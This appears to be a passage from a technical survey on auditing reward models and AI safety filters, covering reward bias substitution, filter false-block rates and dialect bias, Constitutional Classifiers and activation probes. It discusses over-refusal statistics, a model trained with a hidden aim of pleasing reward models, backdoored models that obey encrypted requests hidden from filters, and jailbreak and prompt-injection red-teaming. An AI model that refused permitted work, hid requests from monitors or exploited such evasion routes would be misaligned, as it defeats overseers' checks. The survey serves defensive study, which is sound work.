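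A further experiment explains the difference. Amrhein and Sennrich made single changes to human translations, kept the 100 samples fixed, and measured how far the average score fell. For German to English, changing one digit lowered the score by 0.024 points, while changing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270, about 11 times as much. The scores of two good human translations of the same sentence typically differed by about 0.11. COMET does penalise a wrong digit, but ordinary differences in wording easily outweigh the penalty. A counterfactual pair can therefore falsely reassure an auditor. The auditor should compare the size of an effect with the usual spread of scores among candidates for one prompt.

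The fault also appeared when the researchers used human references instead of other samples. On average, changing numbers lowered the score by 0.068 points, changing names by 0.123, and changing nouns by 0.360.

They then tried to fix COMET by adding about 61,000 training examples with wrong numbers and names to the original 640,000. The version retrained with the largest penalty for these errors became more sensitive to several of them than to similar errors in nouns, but changing a digit still lowered its score too little. Using it to choose among English-to-German translations raised agreement with the reference on people's names from 54% to 60%, compared with 62% for both BLEU and chrF++. The researchers suggest that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which may be hard to undo with later training.

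This kind of audit finds only errors that the candidates contain. It helped that the translation model here was fairly weak, because its samples included plenty of wrong numbers. Someone also has to notice the fault in the winners before measuring it. The same approach works for reward models. An auditor can draw 100 answers to each prompt, let the reward model pick one, and read the winners beside a random selection of the rest.

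### Planting a bias to test the auditor

If an audit finds nothing, the scorer may be sound or the audit may be weak. One way to tell is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases, giving it the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams that didn't know the aim investigated the model, and three identified it. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and had no access to its weights or training data.

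The exercise involved only four teams and one model, so it can't give a reliable success rate. It may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data described the biases in plain language, which wouldn't be true of biases that arise by accident. It also tested the model that wrote the text rather than the scorer. One study added half a point to the score of answers with an unusual trait to trace the use of training data. An operator could test an audit of a reranker by adding the same kind of bonus and asking auditors who don't know the trait to find it. Repeating this with smaller bonuses would show how weak a preference the audit can detect.

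### When a fix moves the problem

Once an auditor finds a bias, the developer will usually try to remove it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong. They trained a small Llama model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens.

| Result | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
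| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model became much less accurate when it had to write its own answers, and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither measure, so the penalty caused the changes.

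The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that removing one bias from a score pushes the optimisation towards another. A length penalty discourages caveats because they make answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. These two effects probably explain the rise in confidence. It is less clear that they explain the 15-point fall in accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave less room to work out the facts.

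An auditor might expect to catch such a failure by comparing the old and new scorers on a good test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed test set can guarantee this. For any given strength of optimisation, they construct four base models for which every result on the test set is identical, while the same fix has four different effects:

- quality improves and no other bias changes
- quality improves but another bias changes
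- quality gets worse and another bias changes
- quality gets worse and no other bias changes.

This holds for any statistic the auditor calculates from the test set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in it.

The proof needs only three features of an answer: length (L), confidence (C) and substance (S), each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. True quality is S, but the scorer computes L + C + S. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. The auditor correctly finds that length adds one point per unit, and the developer subtracts it, leaving C + S. This looks like a complete success on the test set, where the score no longer depends on length and its correlation with true quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

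The effect in use depends on how the features are related in the base model's own texts. If they are normally distributed, the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n shifts each feature's average by λ times its covariance with the score. Removing L from the score therefore has these effects:

change in average quality = −λ × cov(L, S)

change in average confidence = −λ × cov(L, C)

An auditor can't learn either covariance from the test set, because the base model didn't write the texts in it. The table shows four possible base models with λ = 1.

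| The base model's longer answers are… | cov(L, C) | cov(L, S) | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worse | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| worse and more cautious | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| slightly better and more cautious | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| better | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the bias towards length had helped by accident because this base model's longer answers had more substance, so removing the bias also removed that benefit.

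The published proof uses +0.5 for cov(L, C) in the two middle cases, so confidence falls there. This fall still counts as substitution because the formal definition covers a change in either direction. The table uses −0.5 instead, which gives the more worrying case, where confidence rises, without affecting the argument.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. A test set whose responses resemble the base model's will often give the right answer. However, removing a bias usually changes the scale of the scores, which affects soft best-of-n in the same way as changing λ. This can make soft selection stronger or weaker without affecting ranking accuracy, so tests that check only the order of the scores will miss it.

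Published fixes sometimes fail in practice. Lamparth and colleagues tested one that adjusts scores for length, using best-of-n with five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across the whole data set. Within individual prompts, though, four of the reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The overall figure was misleading for a reranker, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. In one case, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

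### Audits that avoid the limit

The surest approach is to run the system with the old scorer and then the new one, and measure how much output quality and other biases change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements distinguish the four cases. This is almost true by definition, since the cases are defined by those changes, but it shows what an auditor has to measure.

A log of the deployed model's candidates can sometimes replace the new run. If the auditor knows λ, they can estimate both outputs by weighting each candidate by e^(λr), once with the old scores and once with the new ones. For ordinary best-of-n, the auditor can replay the choice with each scorer, as in the support example. Both methods become unreliable when selection strongly favours texts that the base model rarely produces, because a few candidates then determine the result. Whole-vocabulary scoring and counterfactual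 pairs from a public data set don't avoid this limit, but they are useful for finding biases to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a fix with at least two base models from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These traits are often linked. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A preference for short answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones, although the length penalty in the training experiment had no clear effect on sycophancy.

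Passing such an audit rules out substitution only among the traits the auditor measured. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing these biases. Twelve reported better quality after optimisation but didn't track enough other traits to rule out substitution. Another 13 didn't measure quality after optimisation. In the other five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised model's answers.

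## Where do learned safety filters err, and who bears the errors?

If harmful exchanges are rare, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even when the filter is very accurate. Suppose a chat service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter misses 5% of harmful exchanges and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. It blocks 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 1% of its blocks are correct.

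More generally, let π be the share of exchanges that are harmful, A the false acceptance rate and B the false block rate. Then

share of blocks that are right = π(1 − A) / [π(1 − A) + (1 − π)B].

The table keeps A at 5% and B at 0.1%.

| Harmful exchanges | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

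Catching every harmful exchange would barely change the last figure. For half of those blocks to be correct, the false block rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000. The problem is hard to see in many test sets because around half of their texts are harmful.

An exchange that this filter blocks is still about 940 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, so a block is a good reason to look more closely. But a single block is weak evidence against the user, and an operator who suspended accounts on that basis would mostly suspend innocent people.

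The effect also appears in real measurements. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made a language model less toxic by filtering its training data, its outputs or both. They then asked people to rate the outputs and scored them with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. After the strongest measures, people judged most outputs that scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

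Base rates probably explain part of this. Suppose 10% of a model's texts are toxic, and three in four texts with a certain filter score are toxic. If the developer cuts the toxic share to 1% and the filter scores toxic and non-toxic texts as it did before, only about one in five texts with that score will be toxic. Improving the base model can therefore increase the share of blocked texts that aren't toxic, even though the filter hasn't changed.

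### What moving the threshold trades

If a filter blocks texts that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold blocks more harmless texts as well as more harmful ones. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and average 0 for harmless texts and 2.5 for harmful ones.

| Threshold | False acceptances | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 50% | 0.6% |
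| 1.66 | 20% | 5% |
| 1.22 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.86 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% |

Cutting false acceptances from 50% to 20% adds about four percentage points of false blocks, while cutting them from 5% to 1% adds about 23. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that uses only these scores can produce fewer false blocks at the same rate of false acceptances. To reduce them further, the operator needs a scorer that better separates text that should be blocked from text that should be accepted.

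An operator can also set the threshold to guarantee a maximum false acceptance rate, but this requires many harmful examples. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested this approach with 23 scorers on AgentDojo, a test for AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending email), using 97 ordinary tasks and 35 instructions of the kind an attacker might plant in something the agent reads. With half of the examples available for setting the threshold, all 23 scorers had to block everything to guarantee a 5% limit. At a 10% limit, one of the better scorers let through only 1% of the planted instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

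With n harmful examples, this method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) without blocking everything. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 examples, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. The guarantee also assumes that future harmful texts resemble the examples.

### Error rates of current guard models

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues reported results for 18 guard models on TRACE, their benchmark in English and Chinese. The average F1 was 75.8 out of 100 on prompts, 70.5 on responses and 66.3 on reasoning. About 46% of the reasoning texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every one of them would score 63, only about three points below the average. Six of the 18 models scored below 63.

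F1 also doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false blocks or false acceptances. On reasoning, Google's ShieldGemma-9B scored 59.0 and WildGuard 59.6, but ShieldGemma made mostly false blocks and WildGuard mostly false acceptances. Llama Guard 2 leaned towards false blocks, and the larger version of Llama Guard 3 towards false acceptances. An operator who upgraded from one to the other would have seen similar F1 scores on responses but quite different mistakes.

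The most balanced models still made many errors of both kinds:

| Guard model | Text it judged | False acceptances | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Responses | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Reasoning | 13.7% | 15.8% |

Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than TRACE, whose safe responses include some answers to harmful prompts, which are harder to tell apart from unsafe responses. In the Microsoft study of where to filter, only about 0.1% of safe everyday prompts led to a block, although the study used a different filter. TRACE's labels also come mainly from a majority vote of three language models, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. Other errors are easy to recognise, such as when a guard model from OpenAI flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

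A guard model's explanations may not help people review what it blocks. Three of the model families in the test explain their verdicts, but even the best family's explanations had only 12–15% word overlap with the passages that justified the label. This measure probably understates how useful the explanations are, because paraphrasing lowers it.

Scores also depend on how closely the test resembles the filter's training data. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same design of guard model on three data sets. On ToxicChat's test prompts, the version trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 of 83.7, while the other two reached about 70.

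The difference can be larger for kinds of harm that a filter's developers didn't have in mind. Llama Guard 3's categories mostly describe harmful content, such as violent or sexual text. Ray tested it on 60 agent actions written for the purpose, and it flagged 85% of the violations with a false block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, it flagged only 54% of the 35 planted instructions, with a false block rate of 10%. With so few instructions, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. An operator who tracked only false blocks would have seen almost no difference between the two settings.

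Safety filters err partly because a harmful action can look exactly like a harmless one. A bank transfer is fine if the account holder asked for it, but theft if the request came from a stranger's email. Ray made 123 pairs in which the action was identical and only the source of the instruction differed. A scorer that receives only the action has to give both versions the same score, so changing the threshold can't separate them. When the scorers also received the source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

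### How far filters agree

Filters that measured the same thing would flag mostly the same texts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared seven filters on 308,308 sentences from the web. Three were guard models (Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge), and four were pretraining filters, which developers use to remove text from a language model's training data. The pretraining filters were two classifiers and two word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms.

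The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two filters that each flag 10% of sentences at random will agree on 82% of all sentences. If they agreed on 90%, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Sexual word list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
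| Sexual word list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Sexual word list and Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard both agreed more with one pretraining filter, a list of sexual words, than with Llama Guard. The other three pretraining filters agreed only weakly with any of the guard models.

Some of this disagreement comes from different policies. Among sentences that no pretraining filter flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the way a text represents people, and nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's were for politically sensitive topics. Blocking the same text can therefore be an error under one developer's rules and correct under another's. The guard models also received these web sentences as if a user had typed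 them, which is not their usual input.

Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one from training data. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by the pretraining filters and 91.3% of the text flagged by the guard models. These figures probably overstate the error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also didn't always agree (kappa 0.46). In their notes, they gave opposite reasons for similar texts, for example citing the objectification of women as a reason to remove some advertisements for sex work and the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep others.

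### Dialect and identity

An average false block rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose the rate is 5% for 1% of a service's users and about 0.05% for everyone else. The average is then about 0.1%. Someone who sends 50 messages a day would get two or three false blocks a day in the first group and about one every 40 days in the second.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four early methods for making GPT-2 less toxic. One was best-of-10 with a toxicity classifier as the reranker. People compared the results with ordinary GPT-2 output, using the openings of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English as prompts. The methods reduced toxicity, but they damaged quality more when the opening was in African-American English. In particular, those texts drifted off topic more.

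Xu and colleagues traced this to the classifiers' training data. Labellers often didn't know African-American English and mistook it for abuse. Many of the truly toxic comments also attacked minorities, so the classifiers learned to associate the words for those groups with toxicity. Stronger settings made the problem worse. For one method, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English before any intervention, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

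Welbl and colleagues found similar effects after filtering a model's training data. The model became worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially African-American English and text about women and ethnic minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the filtered model's outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The model's responses to tweets in African-American English also received higher automatic toxicity scores than its responses to tweets in White-aligned English, but human raters found little difference.

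They also showed why the average loss per token can miss this bias when the filter works on outputs. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it can raise the average loss on a text of n tokens by at most ln(1/ε)/n. A filter that rejected 99% of 500-token texts about women would raise the loss on them by less than 0.01 nats per token. This is another case where a small shift in the overall distribution can almost eliminate one trait.

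The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues shows that current guard models still flag sentences more often when they mention certain groups. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged for each identity or region mentioned.

| Sentence mentions | Sexual word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
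| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. This also makes the differences hard to interpret. If the web contains more pornography about women than about men, a filter that responds only to sexual content would flag sentences about women more often. Repeated sexual advertising could also explain the extreme figures for Central America. Counterfactual sentence pairs that differ only in the identity word would help separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, people who write about these groups in similar language are more likely to have their text blocked.

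### A control for unfamiliar text

Filters might make more mistakes on dialect simply because it is unfamiliar. Kim, Choi and Kim tested this in *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), using filters for prompts to image generators. They used a language model to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. For comparison, they added random typos to each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as its dialect version, as measured by an embedding model.

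The table shows changes in percentage points from the standard prompts. NSFW-T and LatentGuard are publicly available filters.

| Filter and measure | Variety | Dialect | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, false blocks | Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| NSFW-T, false blocks | African-American English | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, false blocks | Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| LatentGuard, false blocks | African-American English | +4.3 | +3.1 |
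| OpenAI's moderation service, harmful prompts caught | African-American English | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service, harmful prompts caught | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 |

NSFW-T's false block rate rose from 15.6% on standard English prompts to 43.8% on Chicano English. Unfamiliar text explains almost none of this increase, because typos that changed the prompts just as much had no effect. The cause is less clear for LatentGuard and OpenAI's service. Typos account for most of LatentGuard's extra false blocks on African-American English, and for more than half of the drop in how many harmful prompts OpenAI's service caught in Jamaican English. NSFW-T blocked fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, so some dialects don't fare worse.

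Harmful prompts that a filter misses in a dialect can hurt its speakers too, if the images target people in their own community.

No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues translated them back into standard English with a different model and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity. However, the harmless prompts in Chicano English, which produced the study's largest effect, are its least certain translations. By the measure used to match the typos, they were only slightly closer to their originals (0.61) than unrelated prompts on the same subject were (0.56).

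Correcting these errors may require little dialect data. When the researchers retrained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false block rates for dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. When dialects made up 1% of the training data, or about 40 prompts, the difference fell to 0.1 points. This was an easy test, since the classifier reached almost perfect accuracy and the training and test prompts came from the same translation process. Real dialect writing would probably require more examples.

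### When a cautious threshold makes sense

The case for a cautious threshold is that a false acceptance can do far more damage than a false block. Suppose it is M times as costly. If a text has probability p of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when pM is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (M + 1).

If M is 1,000, the filter should block any text with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the opening example, the filter makes 10,000 false blocks but prevents as much harm as 95,000 false blocks would cause, even though 99% of its blocks are wrong. This argument is strong for filters aimed at catastrophic misuse, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but weak for filters aimed at rude language.

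The operator also has to judge a change in threshold by the blocks it adds. Suppose a lower threshold catches 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges but raises the false block rate to 0.5%. The filter as a whole still looks worthwhile, because it prevents harm worth 98,000 and its false blocks cause harm worth 50,000. But lowering the threshold isn't worthwhile, because it prevents only 3,000 more in harm while causing 40,000 more. The added benefit is even smaller if the base model would have refused some of the extra harmful requests anyway.

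Caution does little harm when the system can replace a blocked text with an equally good one, as in Redwood's story generator. It does much more harm when the filter removes a hotline number from an answer to someone in distress. Welbl and colleagues don't consider it safe for a language model to write slurs that some groups have reclaimed and can use safely among themselves, because a model belongs to no such group. They accept exceptions for some applications. Their reasoning doesn't justify blocking prompts that contain these words, since a member of the group may have written them.

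The simple rule assumes that a block doesn't affect what happens next. Ray tested this by running a small agent through AgentDojo 949 times with a strict filter and 949 times without one. The filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the filter, yet the filter blocked 85% of actions and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, the filter prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was on, because the agent did something different after a block.

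An operator could limit these harms by using a strict threshold only for the most dangerous subjects. The filter would have to tell subjects apart, which current guard models do poorly. On TRACE, PolyGuard-8B was the best of the 18 models at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones, but its F1 for naming the type of risk was only 17. The highest F1 that Wu and colleagues measured on this task was 62, from an OpenAI model.

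## Can a separate filter be enough to make a system safe?

For some language models, better training could never make a filter catch every harmful request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) construct models that obey harmful requests hidden in prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They conclude that a filter can't make a model safe if its designers have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model prompts and read its outputs but can't use its weights or activations. Developers have still built filters that withstand attackers much better than earlier ones did, partly by dropping that restriction.

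### A message the filter has no time to read

The proof for prompt filters combines two ideas. The first is that text can carry a hidden message in the random choices used to generate it. If a program picks between two equally likely words by tossing a coin, a reader who knows the probabilities can work out the toss from the word. An attacker can replace the coin tosses with the bits of an encrypted message. Those bits look random, so the resulting prompts look just like innocent ones to anyone without the key.

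The second idea is to lock the key in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the results start 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and end at 16. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut by knowing that 77 = 7 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle the two primes are too large for the solver to find, and cryptographers believe that extra computers can't speed up the squaring much, because each step needs the result of the one before.

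A model that spends long enough on the puzzle can recover the key, decrypt the request and answer it. A much faster filter can't. The theorem therefore depends on these conditions:

- time-lock puzzles of this kind are secure, which is widely believed but unproved
- innocent prompts vary enough to carry a hidden message
- the model looks for such messages and obeys them
- the filter runs much faster than the model.

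Under the last condition, if the model takes about t steps, the proof covers only filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some unspecified number below 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a million steps, the proof would cover only filters that took fewer than about a thousand. It doesn't cover a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model.

Ball and colleagues think it realistic that a filter would be much less powerful than the model it guards. If the two were equally powerful, they argue, the developer would have to ask how to make the filter itself safe, and could perhaps do without the untrusted model. But a developer can train a copy of a capable model to only classify text, which is easier to test than answering every question. Anthropic's first prototype used classifiers based on the same model they guarded.

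Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. They assume that the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. Someone would have to build this back door into the model, so these theorems matter most to a company that gets its model from a supplier it doesn't trust and hopes to make it safe with its own filter.

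### Harm that is hard to recognise

In the first theorem, the model answers the hidden request as it would an open one. An output filter could still catch the answer if it were recognisably dangerous, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. They alter a model so that its outputs contain hidden puzzles, and define an output as harmful if solving its puzzle reveals harmful content. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the original model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

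This proof depends heavily on how harm is defined. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, makes explicit that the construction replaces the definition of harm along with the model. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their more realistic example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. A filter might not be able to recognise the harm without knowing what would happen if the company followed the plan.

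Some harms, such as leaking a known secret, are easy for a filter to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that compared each response with a fixed list of secrets. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. Because the filter only looks for matching text, an attacker who persuades the model to reveal a secret can't also persuade the filter to let it through. The same method can't work for dangerous advice, because no fixed list could cover all the forms it can take.

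The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than the theorems, which prove only that unfilterable models exist. They don't prove that Claude or Gemini is such a model, and they give no failure rate for real filters. On innocent prompts, the model in the first theorem almost always behaves exactly like the original, so the result is irrelevant to error rates in ordinary use.

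Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but reply that seemingly theoretical weaknesses have been exploited before. In 2016, a thief used one to take more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. This is a good reason not to promise perfect protection, but it doesn't show how likely such a failure is.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described filters that Anthropic had trained mainly on artificial examples. The method works like this:

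1. The developers write a "constitution", a set of rules listing permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known attacks.
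4. The developers train one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses. The second gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop a response partway through.

If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

The main test was for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because making a weapon takes many steps. If there were ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten answers would be about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the chances are not independent, because an attacker who gets one answer will probably get the rest.

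About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a method that got it to answer all ten in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

The better-known figures for added refusals and computing come from a later version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and used 23.7% more computing. With the broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that automated attacks succeeded against the chemical-weapons version 4.4% of the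 time, compared with 86% without classifiers. It also reports that a participant in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further tests showed that attackers could make a prompt and its response each look harmless when read separately. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described the successor system, which therefore uses an exchange classifier that reads the response together with the conversation that led to it.

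The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the team put a first stage in front of it that takes less. In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The first stage only selects exchanges for a second check, so it can raise many false alarms without refusing harmless requests.

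The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of eight dangerous questions in half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
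| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three newer systems combined, which is better evidence of an improvement over the old design. But the team also changed some questions and the rewards between tests.

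Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the table, which uses the team's own version of the older design, the rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate systems refused even less. The 0.05% was measured over a month in which the new system scored real traffic in the background, and it includes everything the system flagged, harmful or not.

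### Why add a probe?

Probes take very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training is harder because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and a simple training method would penalise the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. The team instead gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so one odd word couldn't trigger a block.

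On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and combining the two worked best. A second filter is most useful when it makes different mistakes, and the probe's scores differed more from the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's did, which helps explain the gain. However, the attacks were fixed, so nobody could adapt them to the probe, and the team chose the weights for combining the scores on the same exchanges. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which could burden researchers in the subjects it guards.

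Kramár and colleagues compared one of Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes, which read only the prompt, with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Input | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | False block | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False block | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests | False acceptance | 8.6% | 8.6% |
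| Harmful requests in very long prompts | False acceptance | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | False acceptance | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | False acceptance | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model had disguised | False acceptance | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A probe's design greatly affects how many harmful requests it misses. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text dominated the average. The probe in the table averages its scores over short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest average. It missed only 3%, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

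On disguised requests, Google DeepMind's probe failed about twice as often as a language model that read the text (last row). This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that internal probes are harder to fool. But the two companies' systems cover different subjects, and Anthropic's also examines the response, so both findings may hold for the systems tested. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

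### Do probes answer the theorem?

The proof for prompt filters doesn't apply to probes, which read the model's internal computation. To obey a hidden request, the model in the proof must first solve the puzzle and decrypt the message. A probe could in principle detect the request at that point, without doing the slow work itself.

Unlike the model in the proof, existing models do a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so they would probably have to write out the solution to a long puzzle in their reasoning. A guard model that read the reasoning might then see the decrypted request, unless the guarded model disguised it.

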